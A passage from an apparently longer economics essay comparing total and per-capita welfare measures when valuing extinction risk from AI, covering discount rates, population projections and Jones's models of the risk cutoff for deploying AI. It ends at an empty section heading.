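| Measure | Inferred time preference (ρ) | Effective discount rate (r) | Cost of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (ν = 1) | 3% | 2% | 50 years |
| ν = 0.5 | 2.5% | 2% | 50 years |
| Per-capita (ν = 0) | 2% | 2% | 50 years |

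The planners agree because the return on saving determines the weight each future person gets. The planner who uses total welfare reduces that weight by 3% a year. The planner who uses per-capita welfare discounts by 2% a year but divides by a population that grows 1% a year, so each person's weight also falls by 3% a year.

Economists can therefore choose a value for r without choosing between total and per-capita welfare. Jones does this in his model of growth over time. He sets ρ minus the birth rate at 1% and adds a death rate of 1%, so r is 2%. He uses total welfare, but his results would be the same for a planner who uses per-capita welfare and has a ρ of 2%.

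Growiec and Prettner try discount rates from 0.2% to 5%. They let the same range stand for ρ, ρ − n or ρ − νn, provided that AI doesn't change population growth, because different combinations of ρ, ν and n can produce the same r. But two planners who share the same ρ need different figures from the range when the population is growing. If ρ is 3% and the population grows at 2%, the planner who uses per-capita welfare needs the results for 3%, and the one who uses total welfare needs those for 1%. With logarithmic utility and 10% growth, the first would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone as long as this happened at least 68 years later, while the second would insist on at least 145 years. They would use the same figure if each had inferred ρ from the same market return.

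### How far to trust market returns

The cost of extinction depends on which return economists use, but the agreement between the planners doesn't. In 2005, Baker and colleagues put the average real return on US stocks over the previous half century at about 6.5% a year, but they expected only 4.4% in future, with 2.9% from dividends and share buybacks and 1.5% from growth. With logarithmic utility, r is the return minus the growth rate of the whole economy. The 4.4% forecast therefore gives an r of 2.9%, which makes the future worth about 34 years of present utility. Part of the return on stocks compensates investors for risk, so using the return on a safer asset would give a lower r and a higher cost of extinction.

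*The Paradox of Doom* cites a review of experiments in which individuals discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, compared with about 5% in typical macroeconomic models. At 33%, the future is worth only three years of present utility, and population growth of 1% barely changes that.

Market returns may also already include some compensation for extinction risk. If investors expect a yearly extinction hazard h, they will demand a return of ρ + h + γg under total welfare, and an economist who leaves out h will mistake it for time preference. Adding the hazard when modelling AI would then count the same risk twice.

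A more basic problem is that saving shows how much people care about making future lives better, given that those lives will happen, but not how much they care whether the lives happen at all. People might save a great deal for their grandchildren and still think it would have been no loss to have none. The calculation assumes that a future person's existence and her extra consumption deserve the same weight.

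Economists cannot infer ν from a single market return, but they might be able to infer it from a change in population growth. Baker and colleagues compare growth in US working hours of 1.5% a year from 1958 to 2004 with a forecast of 0.3% for 2015 to 2045. If population growth slowed by the same 1.2 percentage points, the return on saving would not change under total welfare, but it would fall by 0.6 points at ν = 0.5 and by 1.2 points under per-capita welfare.

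They doubt that families give their future members full weight. A family that did so would have as many children as it could, and a country that did the same would care as much about future immigrants as about its own descendants. But this is a claim about how people save, and a planner may have moral reasons to count everyone equally. A fall in returns as population growth slows would not settle how people save, because returns would also fall in a model with separate generations, where the young save for their own old age and slower growth leaves fewer workers to use the existing capital.

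### When the planners disagree again

Some economists and philosophers choose ρ on ethical grounds, regardless of market returns. If both planners use 2%, the loss from extinction is again 50 years under per-capita welfare and 100 under total welfare. The planners also disagree about saving. With the growth rates used above, the total-welfare planner wants people to save until the return falls to 4%, while the per-capita planner wants them to stop at 5%. If the market return is 5%, the total-welfare planner thinks people save too little, and the per-capita planner thinks they save the right amount.

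An economist can accidentally create the same disagreement by moving a value of ρ between models without adjusting it. Moving a ρ of 2% from a per-capita model to a total one doubles the cost of extinction without any new evidence. Moving a ρ of 3% from a total model to a per-capita one cuts the cost from 50 years to 33.

The planners also disagree about the cost of extinction if population growth changes after they have inferred ρ, whether or not AI causes the change. Suppose they have inferred 3% under total welfare and 2% under per-capita welfare, as in the table. If population growth then rises from 1% to 1.5%, the cost of extinction rises to 67 years under total welfare but stays at 50 under per-capita welfare. If growth instead falls to zero, the cost is only 33 years under total welfare and still 50 under per-capita welfare.

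## Growing, level and shrinking populations

Measuring total rather than per-capita welfare doubles the estimated loss from extinction, from 50 years of present welfare to 100, only if the population grows by 1% a year forever. Assuming constant growth simplifies the arithmetic but gives a poor forecast. At 1% a year, the population would grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to 22 billion by 2124 and about 130 billion by 2300.

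### What demographers expect

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slowly to 10.2 billion in 2100. Growth over the 60 years to the peak would average just under 0.4% a year. The estimated chance of a peak this century is 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. As of October 2026, the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship projection.

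Women worldwide now have 2.3 children on average, close to the 2.1 that keeps a population level in the long run. The population will still grow for decades, because past growth has left many young people who have yet to have children. The UN attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054 to this youthful age structure.

Some recent projections are lower. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that humanity has probably already fallen below replacement fertility. They found downward national trends in 219 of the 236 countries they studied, with none leveling off, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Their model projects that the population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026).

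Few demographers look beyond 2100, but Samir KC of IIASA, a research institute in Austria, has projected the world's population to 2300. In his central scenario, described in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), women eventually have 1.75 children on average, and the population peaks around 2080 and falls to 4.2 billion by 2300. His other scenarios for 2300 run from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. An earlier study, described in Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, has a median of 7.5 billion for 2300 and a range of 2 to 26 billion.

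There is little sign so far that birth rates will recover, though they could. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it has not rebounded. Government incentives can raise births in a particular year without much changing the lifetime number. Geruso and Spears conclude that persistently low fertility is likely, though uncertain.

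Even if birth rates recover, the size at which the population settles depends heavily on when they do. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, assume that fertility eventually returns to replacement. In their projections, the population settles at about 8 billion if the return begins in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if it begins in 2175.

### What each path is worth

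If utility per person stays constant, a planner who uses total welfare values the future at

∫ e^(−ρt) × N(t)/N₀ dt

years of present welfare. At a time preference of 2%, the per-capita figure is still 50 years, whatever happens to the population.

Suppose the population grows by 1% a year for 60 years and then stays level. The total planner discounts the first 60 years at 1%, so they are worth (1 − e^(−0.6))/0.01, or about 45 years of present welfare. By then the population is 1.82 times today's, but time preference has cut the weight on each person to 0.30. The rest of the future is therefore worth 1.82 × 0.30/0.02, or about 27 years. The total is about 73 years.

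The same method works for the UN's projection of a rise from 8.2 to 10.3 billion people over 60 years. That is growth of 0.38% a year, which makes those years worth 38. A level population afterward adds 19, for a total of 57. Growth will probably be faster at the start, since the UN's figures imply that about 1.8 billion of the extra 2.1 billion people will be added by 2054. Allowing for that raises the total to about 59.

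The table assumes steady growth or decline between the dates given. It also has to assume a rate of decline after *Terra Incognita*'s peak, and 0.5% a year is only an illustration.

| Population path | Total welfare | Per-capita welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year for ever | 100 years | 50 years |
| Grows 1% a year for 60 years, then stays level | 73 | 50 |
| UN: 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then stays level | 57 | 50 |
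| KC: peaks around 2080, 4.2 billion in 2300, keeps falling | 55 | 50 |
| *Terra Incognita*: 9.0 billion in 2056, then falls 0.5% a year | 48 | 50 |
| Falls 0.5% a year from now on | 40 | 50 |

On the last two paths, the total planner instead loses less from extinction than the per-capita planner does. If the population peaks at 9.0 billion in 2056, this happens when it then declines faster than about 0.3% a year. At a decline of 1% a year, the future is worth only 44 years to the total planner.

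KC's projected population falls by more than half between 2100 and 2300, but this barely changes the result, because time preference cuts the weight on each person to about 22% by 2100 and everything after 2300 adds only about a tenth of a year. Even if the population rose steadily to 26 billion in 2300, the top of the range in the earlier study, the future would be worth only 63 years. A permanent decline of 0.5% a year would leave about 2 billion people in 2300, the bottom of that range.

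These figures use the same time preference for both planners. With the rates inferred earlier from market returns (3% under total welfare and 2% under per-capita welfare), the UN path would be worth 37 years to the total planner and 50 to the per-capita planner.

### How far apart the two measures can be

There is a simple limit on how much more total welfare can make of the future. Suppose the population never exceeds k times today's, so that N(t)/N₀ ≤ k in every year. If utility is never negative, multiplying both sides by e^(−ρt) × u(c(t)) and adding up over time gives

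∫ e^(−ρt) × N(t)/N₀ × u(c(t)) dt ≤ k × ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c(t)) dt.

The left side is the value of the future under total welfare, per person now alive, and the integral on the right is its value under per-capita welfare. The total planner therefore values the future at most k times as highly as the per-capita planner does, whatever the discount rate or consumption growth. With an intermediate population weight, the limit is k^ν.

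If the population never exceeds the UN's peak, k is 10.3/8.2, or 1.26. With constant utility and a level population after the peak, the total planner values the future 1.08 times as highly as the per-capita planner at a time preference of 5%, 1.15 times at 2% and 1.22 times at 0.5%. The ratio approaches 1.26 as time preference approaches zero. On this path, someone who rejects discounting can still think extinction is enormously bad, but using total rather than per-capita welfare contributes little to that conclusion.

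The gap is large only if the population keeps growing. If growth of 1% a year stops when the population reaches k times today's, the future is worth 100 − 50/k years at a time preference of 2%. Stopping after one doubling gives 75 years, and stopping after a tenfold increase, to 82 billion people, gives 95. The gap depends even more on continued growth when the growth rate is higher. If the population grows by 1.5% a year for ever, the future is worth 200 years, but if growth stops after one doubling, it is worth only 81.

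If the population never rises above its present size, k is 1, and total welfare cannot give the higher figure.

### Growth per person and growth in total

A changing population also makes "2% growth" ambiguous, because total consumption and consumption per person then grow at different rates. Jones's growth rates of 2% without AI and 10% with it are for consumption per person, but a forecaster might instead predict those rates for the whole economy. If total consumption grows at 2% and the population at 1%, consumption per person grows at only about 1%.

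The next table uses logarithmic utility, which starts at 6 and rises each year by the growth rate of consumption per person. The rate of time preference is 2%. The figures are in units of utility per person now alive.

| Population growth | Total welfare, 2% growth per person | Per-capita welfare, 2% growth per person | Total welfare, 2% growth overall | Per-capita welfare, 2% growth overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
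| 1% | 800 | 350 | 700 | 325 |
| 0% | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| −0.5% | 272 | 350 | 280 | 363 |

If growth per person is fixed, the per-capita planner doesn't care how the population changes. If overall growth is fixed, the same planner prefers a shrinking population, because fewer people share the same output. The total planner prefers a growing population in both cases, but less strongly when overall growth is fixed.

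With logarithmic utility, the gain from AI is the same in both cases. Subtracting population growth of 1% turns 2% and 10% into 1% and 9%, so the difference is still 8 percentage points. Only the value of the future without AI changes, and the planner puts that future at risk by building AI.

Whether a model should fix growth per person or overall growth depends on what people contribute to production. If twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce twice as much, extra people need not make anyone poorer, and it makes sense to fix growth per person. If AI does nearly all the work, or land and energy limit output, an extra person mostly takes a share of what would have been produced anyway, and it makes more sense to fix overall growth. If AI moves the modelled economy from the first case to the second, the model should probably switch assumptions too.

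A shrinking population could also slow growth per person. Jones has argued that it might eventually end growth, since fewer people have fewer new ideas, though AI might supply the ideas instead. Aging could lower output per adult too. Spears and colleagues calculate that if fertility settles at 1.2 children per woman, as in East Asia today, there will eventually be 1.5 people over 65 for every working-age adult. Japan had about 0.5 in 2019. If only working-age adults produced anything, a rise from 0.5 to 1.5 would cut output per adult by 40%, with no change in output per worker.

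### Whether populations recover from a catastrophe

So far the choice has been between extinction and a population that follows its projected path, but a catastrophe might kill many people and leave others alive. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the war that kills everyone was much worse than the one that kills 99%, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. This assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would eventually rebuild the population.

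Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test that assumption against standard models of how many children people have. They use a measure close to total welfare, with no time preference, and ask which outcomes a donor should pay to prevent.

They suppose that governments care only about people alive now, and spend on each danger until the last dollar does equal good by that standard. A donor who cares about all generations then does best by looking for dangers with the highest ratio of

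(share of all current and future lives lost) / (share of current lives lost).

For extinction, the ratio is 100%/100%, or 1. If a disaster kills half of humanity and the population soon recovers, the ratio is close to zero, because nearly all future people still live. If the population stays at half of what it would have been, the ratio is 50%/50%, which is also 1, so preventing the disaster is as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

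Whether the population recovers depends on the model:

- In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster there is more land for each survivor, so people become richer and have more children until the population is back to its old size.
- If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. A population cut in half stays at half its former path.
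- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern fertility, survivors have more capital each and earn higher wages. They can afford more children, but taking time off work to raise them costs more.

Alexandrie and Eden put standard numbers into the Barro-Becker model. When a disaster kills less than about 13% of people, the population partly recovers. When it kills more, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one, and the ratio of long-run to initial loss is highest for disasters that kill about 35%. They warn that the numbers are uncertain and show only that some smaller disasters could be better targets than extinction.

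The more robust result concerns disasters that destroy capital as well as people. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, machines and buildings. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages don't change, and neither does the number of children people choose to have. The population stays 50% lower than it would have been without the war. This result doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the Barro-Becker model, but it does assume that land and other natural resources don't limit production. If they do, each survivor has more of them, and the population can recover.

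Alexandrie and Eden also describe a way to make the population permanently larger. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the increase is permanent and the expected number of future lives is 10^24, spending $100 this way leads to about 2.75 × 10^11 extra lives. That is more than 1,000 times a published estimate for spending on biosecurity. They don't take the figure literally, since it depends on the fertility model holding indefinitely. It also depends on a vast future population, since 10^24 lives would take 10^16 years at 10 billion lives a century.

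One reply is that Malthusian conditions may return. Families that have many children could make up a growing share of humanity, or AI could expand the economy until energy or land runs short. Alexandrie and Eden accept that either could happen, but cite doubts in other work about whether high-fertility groups will keep their high birth rates. Humanity would also have to survive long enough for a slow recovery to take place. At an extinction risk of 1% a century, the chance of surviving 100,000 years is about 0.004%.

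Governments also don't have a separate budget for each size of disaster. Spending on vaccines, for example, reduces both the risk of a pandemic that kills 1% of people and the risk of one that kills everyone. The ratio can rank outcomes, but it is harder to use for ranking the things a donor can buy.

Discounting changes Parfit's comparison even if the population recovers. Suppose the population would otherwise have stayed level, a disaster kills 99% of people, and the survivors take 300 years of steady growth to replace them. With constant utility per person and a time preference of 2%, the total planner loses 48 years of present welfare, almost as much as the 50 lost to extinction. At a time preference of 0.1%, the loss is 208 years from the disaster and 1,000 from extinction. Parfit's view that extinction is much worse therefore holds under total welfare only at a very low discount rate,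 whereas under per-capita welfare it holds at any discount rate, provided the survivors live as well as before.

### How many people are still to come

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) makes a related criticism of people who put an enormous value on preventing extinction. He argues that they tend to ask how many people a planet or galaxy could support, when they should ask how many are likely to live there. William MacAskill, for example, considers a future in which 10 billion people live in each century for 500 million years, which comes to 5 × 10^16 lives.

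Demographic projections give a very different number. Thorstad cites Geruso and Spears (2023), which suggests that only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. Spears and colleagues get 26 billion in a similar projection. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so four-fifths of all births would already have happened. Their projection assumes that fertility stays low, and they don't claim that their methods can predict what people would do once the population became very small.

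Thorstad considers two reasons why fertility might recover. High-fertility groups could grow as a share of the population, but he points out that their birth rates are falling too, and that many of their descendants will not want large families. Technology could make raising children easier, but washing machines, disposable diapers and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are less sure. On current evidence they expect a small rebound at most, but they add that AI could change this, in a passage reposted by Sawyer (2026) in *New Paper*.

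Thorstad also tries a much more optimistic model, in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light and quickly fills each new region with people. In the original version, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than the same money spent on global health if the background risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers instead spend 1,000 years building up each new planet before moving on to the next star, about five light-years away, the risk has to be below about 0.15% a century. The example shows that population growth matters even when there is almost no limit on space, although the 1,000-year delay is his own guess.

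One reply is that even a small chance of a huge population counts for a lot. If there is a 1% chance of MacAskill's 5 × 10^16 lives, the expected number is 5 × 10^14, about 20,000 times the 26 billion in the low-fertility projection. Demographic forecasts alone cannot rule out a chance that small. Thorstad answers that the corrections compound. At an extinction risk of 20% a century, which is close to some prominent estimates for this century, the expected number of lives falls from MacAskill's 5 × 10^16 to about 40 billion, even if 10 billion people live in every century that humanity survives. The expected number stays very large only if there is a reasonable chance both that the population stays large and that the risk soon becomes tiny.

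I think the reply succeeds against anyone who treats the demographic projections as certain, but it has little force in the economic models.

At a time preference of 2%, a population that stays at 10.3 billion forever makes the future worth 57 years of present welfare, while KC's shrinking population makes it worth 55. The number of future lives differs almost two-million-fold between the two cases, but the value differs by only two years of present welfare because nearly all of those lives are too far in the future to add much after discounting.

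Thorstad's argument also implies that, under total welfare without discounting, raising the birth rate may do more good than preventing extinction if only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born when there could be far more. A per-capita planner would see no value in the extra people themselves. Thorstad adds that digital minds might be much more likely than humans to fill the space available to them.

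## A single gamble on extinction

The planner weighs the welfare lost in extinction against the welfare AI would add if it succeeded, and both depend on the discount rate. The simplest case is a gamble that society takes once. Jones has two models of this gamble. Total and per-capita welfare lead to the same choice in the first model but can lead to opposite choices in the second.

### When everything happens at once

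In Jones's first model, the planner chooses how many years' worth of AI to use, T. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and adds an extinction risk of h. All the growth and all the danger arrive immediately. If humanity survives, everyone consumes c = e^(gT) times as much as today, for ever, with no further growth. Expected welfare is

e^(−hT) × N × u(c)/ρ.

One more year of use gives each person g × u′(c) × c in extra utility, but puts h × u(c) at risk. The planner stops when the two are equal. Dividing both by h × u′(c) × c gives the rule

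v(c*) = g/h,

where v is the value of a year of life and c* is the level of consumption at which the planner switches the AI off. (Jones uses δ for the risk per year of use, so he writes the rule as v(c*) = g/δ.)

N, ρ and the population weight do not appear in the rule because they scale the gain and the loss equally. If the population grows steadily, N/ρ becomes N₀^ν/r, which also cancels. A planner who uses total welfare therefore runs the AI for exactly as long as one who uses per-capita welfare.

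With 10% growth and a 1% extinction risk for each year of use, g/h is 10. A year of life is currently worth six years of consumption, so the planner keeps using AI until a year of life is worth ten.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Extinction risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

At γ = 1, v is 6 + log c, so log c has to rise by 4 for v to reach 10, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. At γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

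If the risk is 2% for each year of use, g/h is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature. The planner uses the AI only if the risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones calls his 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", but at γ = 1 the planner uses the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and never uses it if the risk is 2%.

The answer also depends on whose value of life the planner uses. Jones notes that poor people would be more willing to gamble. Adhami and colleagues found an average v of 2.7 across 101 countries. With that average and logarithmic utility, a planner facing the 2% risk would run the AI for 23 years and accept a 37% chance of extinction. Using a global value of life instead of an American one therefore changes the decision completely in this model, although switching from total to per-capita welfare has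 no effect on it.

The planner chooses the 33% risk in the table but would accept a higher one. If the only options were a 55-fold rise in consumption or no AI, utility would be 10 with successful AI and 6 without AI, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40%. At γ = 2, the planner chooses a 4.4% risk but would accept up to 5.7% for the rise in consumption that comes with it.

### When growth takes time

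In Jones's second model, growth happens over time, but humanity still faces a single extinction risk, δ, at the start. If humanity survives, consumption per person grows at 10% a year forever instead of 2%. The version described here assumes that AI doesn't change death rates.

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, utility after t years is 7 − e^(−gt). Adding this up at an effective discount rate r gives

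U = 7/r − 1/(r + g).

At r = 2%, the future is worth 350 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI and 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with it. The cutoff is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI) = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

This is Jones's published figure. He gets 1.9% at γ = 3 and 35% at γ = 1.01, where utility is almost logarithmic. A slide in his later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), illustrates the intuition for the low figures with the remark that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV. The slide gives the cutoff as "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3, but in his paper that is true only at γ = 3.

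### The same risk, opposite advice

Jones chooses r directly, so he doesn't compare two planners who share the same time preference but use different welfare measures. His formula allows that comparison. If time preference is 2% and the population grows by 1% a year, r is 2% under per-capita welfare and 1% under total welfare. With logarithmic utility, the future is worth 6/r + g/r².

| Curvature and measure | Future without AI | Future with successful AI | Risk cutoff |
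|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, per-capita | 325.0 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| γ = 2, total | 666.7 | 690.9 | 3.5% |
| γ = 1, per-capita | 350 | 550 | 36% |
| γ = 1, total | 800 | 1,600 | 50% |

Suppose γ is 2 and the risk is 4%. The per-capita planner expects 0.96 × 341.7 = 328 from deploying the AI, compared with 325 without it, and so deploys it. The total planner expects 0.96 × 690.9 = 663 from deploying it, compared with 667 without it, and so refuses.

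Now suppose utility is logarithmic and the risk is 45%. The per-capita planner expects 0.55 × 550 = 303, which is less than 350, and refuses. The total planner expects 0.55 × 1,600 = 880, which is more than 800, and goes ahead.

Giving more weight to future people therefore doesn't always make a planner more cautious about extinction. A population weight of 0.5 gives cutoffs between the other two, at 4.3% for γ = 2 and 42% for logarithmic utility.

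### Why the curvature of utility decides who is more cautious

At the cutoff, the odds of extinction, δ/(1 − δ), equal the gain from AI divided by the value of the future without it. A lower discount rate raises both the gain and the value of that future, because both include welfare in distant years. The cutoff rises if the gain grows by the larger factor and falls if it grows by the smaller. The next table shows the effect of lowering r from 2% to 1%.

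| Curvature (γ) | Value of the future without AI | Gain from AI | Per-capita cutoff | Total cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 2.29 | × 4.00 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| 1.25 | × 2.16 | × 2.14 | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| 1.5 | × 2.10 | × 1.75 | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| 2 | × 2.05 | × 1.45 | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| 3 | × 2.02 | × 1.26 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The value of the future roughly doubles in every row. The gain from AI quadruples with logarithmic utility but rises by only 45% at γ = 2.

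With logarithmic utility, AI adds 0.08 to each person's yearly utility after one year, 0.8 after ten and 8 after a hundred. Because this gain keeps growing, most of the total gain comes from distant years, and a planner who cares more about those years wants AI more.

At γ = 2, utility cannot rise above 7, and people get close to that limit even without AI. The gap in yearly utility between the futures with and without AI peaks at 0.53 after about 20 years. After a century it falls to 0.14, because people without AI, growing richer at 2% a year, have nearly caught up in utility. Extinction removes the utility of every later year, so giving more weight to distant years increases the loss from extinction much more than the gain from AI.

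The total planner's caution depends on continued growth without AI as well as on the limit on utility. If consumption stayed at today's level without AI, the cutoffs at γ = 2 would be 12.2% under per-capita welfare and 13.2% under total welfare, so the total planner would accept more risk despite the limit on utility. With the benchmark's other values unchanged, growth of just 0.17% a year without AI is enough to make the two cutoffs equal.

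### One formula for the cutoff

A single formula covers all of these cases. Let g₀ be growth without AI and g_A growth with it. For any γ of 1 or more, adding up discounted utility gives

U(g) = [vr + (1 + (γ − 1)v)g] / [r(r + (γ − 1)g)],

where v is today's value of a year of life. Putting this into Jones's definition of the cutoff and simplifying gives

δ* = (g_A − g₀) / {[1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r] × [vr + (1 + (γ − 1)v)g_A]}.

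The discount rate r appears twice in the denominator, with opposite effects on the cutoff. As r falls, the term vr falls, which raises the cutoff. This is because extinction would end people's lives immediately, while the benefits of growth take time to build up, so patience favors the gamble. The term (γ − 1)g₀/r rises as r falls, which lowers the cutoff. This term reflects the catching up, and it disappears if utility is logarithmic or if there is no growth without AI.

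With logarithmic utility, the formula reduces to (g_A − g₀)/(vr + g_A), so the cutoff always rises as the discount rate falls. At γ = 2, the cutoff first rises and then falls as the discount rate falls.

| Effective discount rate (r) | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 36% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% |

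As r approaches zero, the logarithmic cutoff approaches 80% and the cutoff at γ = 2 approaches zero. Two people who both refuse to discount the future could therefore disagree about whether to take the gamble only because they differ on how utility rises with consumption.

At γ = 2, the cutoff peaks at 5.7%, when the discount rate is 4.8%. Above that rate, the planner is too impatient to put much value on growth that takes decades to accumulate. If time preference were 8%, the total planner would again be less cautious, but only slightly, with a cutoff of 5.6% compared with 5.4% for the per-capita planner.

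In general, the cutoff is highest when

r² = (γ − 1) × (1 + (γ − 1)v) × g₀ × g_A/v,

and two planners have the same cutoff when their discount rates multiply to the amount on the right-hand side. For rates of 1% and 2%, this happens at a γ of 1.24. The total planner accepts more risk below that curvature and less above it.

The switching point hardly depends on the value of life, falling only to 1.22 if v is 4. Faster growth with AI lowers it further, to 1.12 at 30% a year. Time preference matters more, and at a rate of 5% the switching point is 1.92.

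### Infinite consumption

Jones also considers a singularity, which he models as AI immediately making consumption infinite. With logarithmic utility, or any γ below 1, welfare is then infinite too, and both planners accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

When γ is above 1, his cutoff for a singularity is

1/[1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r].

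At γ = 2 the cutoff is 7.1% under per-capita welfare and 4.8% under total welfare. The first fraction, 1/7, is the share of the highest possible utility that people don't already have. The second allows for growth that would have happened anyway. A lower discount rate can now only reduce the cutoff, because the benefits of AI arrive immediately. A planner who maximizes total welfare is therefore always more cautious than one who maximizes per-capita welfare.

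Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity." This is roughly right at γ = 2, where infinite consumption raises the per-capita cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%. It is badly wrong with logarithmic utility, where the cutoff rises from 36% to 100%.

### How robust the disagreement is

At most estimated values of γ, the total planner is more cautious than the per-capita planner. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, combine evidence from income tax, saving, consumer demand and insurance into a central estimate of 1.5. Their confidence interval excludes 1, the value in official UK guidance at the time. At γ = 1.5, the cutoffs are 10.3% under per-capita welfare and 8.7% under total welfare.

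But evidence about taxes and insurance comes from people whose incomes differ far less than incomes in the two futures in these models. After a century of 10% growth, people would consume 22,000 times as much as today, compared with seven times as much at 2%. Nobody has observed people that rich, so a utility function that fits today's incomes could be wrong about how much better off they would be.

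With logarithmic utility, years more than a century away supply 41% of the per-capita planner's gain from AI and 74% of the total planner's. If AI raised growth to 10% for only 40 years, after which growth returned to 2%, the cutoffs would fall to 24% under per-capita welfare and 25% under total welfare, even though people would be 55 times richer than today by the end of the boom. Both planners would then refuse the gamble at a 45% risk, where they previously disagreed.

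At γ = 2, the same change barely affects the cutoffs, which are 4.8% and 3.5%, because 40 years of fast growth already takes utility almost to its limit. So the case where the total planner is more cautious is more robust than the case where the per-capita planner is more cautious.

Both disagreements mostly disappear, however, if the population eventually stops growing. On the UN's projection, it grows steadily to 10.3 billion people in 60 years and then stays level. The total planner's cutoff at γ = 2 is then 4.8%, and the per-capita planner's is 4.9%. With logarithmic utility and permanent 10% growth, the cutoffs are 38% and 36%, respectively.

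The cutoffs are also the same, whatever γ is, if each planner infers time preference from market returns.

A lower value of life raises the cutoffs but doesn't change which planner is more cautious for a given γ. When v is 2.7, the cutoffs are 9.4% and 6.7% at γ = 2, and 52% and 63% with logarithmic utility (γ = 1).

### Growiec and Prettner's much lower cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner calculate cutoffs for the same kind of gamble, assuming growth of 1.75% a year without AI. They find that at curvatures of 1.5 and 2, the planner should tolerate almost no risk of extinction.

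Their results also show the reversal. With a time preference of 3% and population growth of 2%, the per-capita planner again uses their results for a rate of 3%, and the total planner uses their results for 1%. The table gives their cutoffs when growth with AI is 20%, then the cutoffs from the formula above for the same growth rates if a year of life is worth six years' consumption.

| Curvature (γ) | Published, r = 3% | Published, r = 1% | With v = 6, r = 3% | With v = 6, r = 1% |
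|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 59% | 48% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 0.25% | 0.20% | 14% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.0011% | 0.0007% | 7.3% | 4.5% |

In both sets of figures, a lower discount rate raises the cutoff with logarithmic utility and reduces it at the higher curvatures. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. That is right for logarithmic utility, but in their table the accepted risk falls at curvatures of 1.5 and 2 when the discount rate drops from 3% to 1%.

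The published cutoffs at the higher curvatures are so low because the model assigns an extremely high value to life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a consumption of 1, so the value of life depends on the unit of consumption. Their logarithmic results fit the formula only if v is 10.8, which means consumption starts at about 47,000 units. These units appear to be dollars per year. If so, life in the model is better than death for anyone who consumes more than a dollar a year.

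With logarithmic utility this does little harm, since a v of 10.8 is less than twice Jones's figure. With higher curvature, v is (c^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1), which at c = 47,000 is about 430 when γ is 1.5 and about 47,000 when γ is 2. A year of life would be worth $20 million in the first case and $2.2 billion in the second, compared with Jones's $250,000.

At γ = 1.5, people today already have 99.5% of the highest utility the model allows. Even infinite wealth could add only half a percent, so no rate of growth can justify an extinction risk much above that. With v at 6, people have 75% of the maximum.

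A different choice of units would remove most of the gap. At γ = 1.5, setting utility to zero at a sixteenth of today's consumption, or about $2,900 a year, gives v = 6 and raises the cutoff at a 3% discount rate from 0.25% to 14%. Higher curvature does make the planner much more cautious, as Growiec and Prettner argue, but the near-zero cutoffs come mostly from the implied value of life.

The paper's text also misstates one cutoff, making it look even smaller. For a discount rate of 3%, growth of 30% and a γ of 1.5, it gives the acceptable risk as about 0.0028%, but the table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

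At a curvature of 0.7, the lowest value tested, utility rises faster with consumption than in the logarithmic case. When AI raises growth to 5% and the discount rate is 3%, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 40%. If the discount rate is 1% instead, the future with AI has infinite value while the future without it has finite value, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

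### Where the estimates of the risk fall

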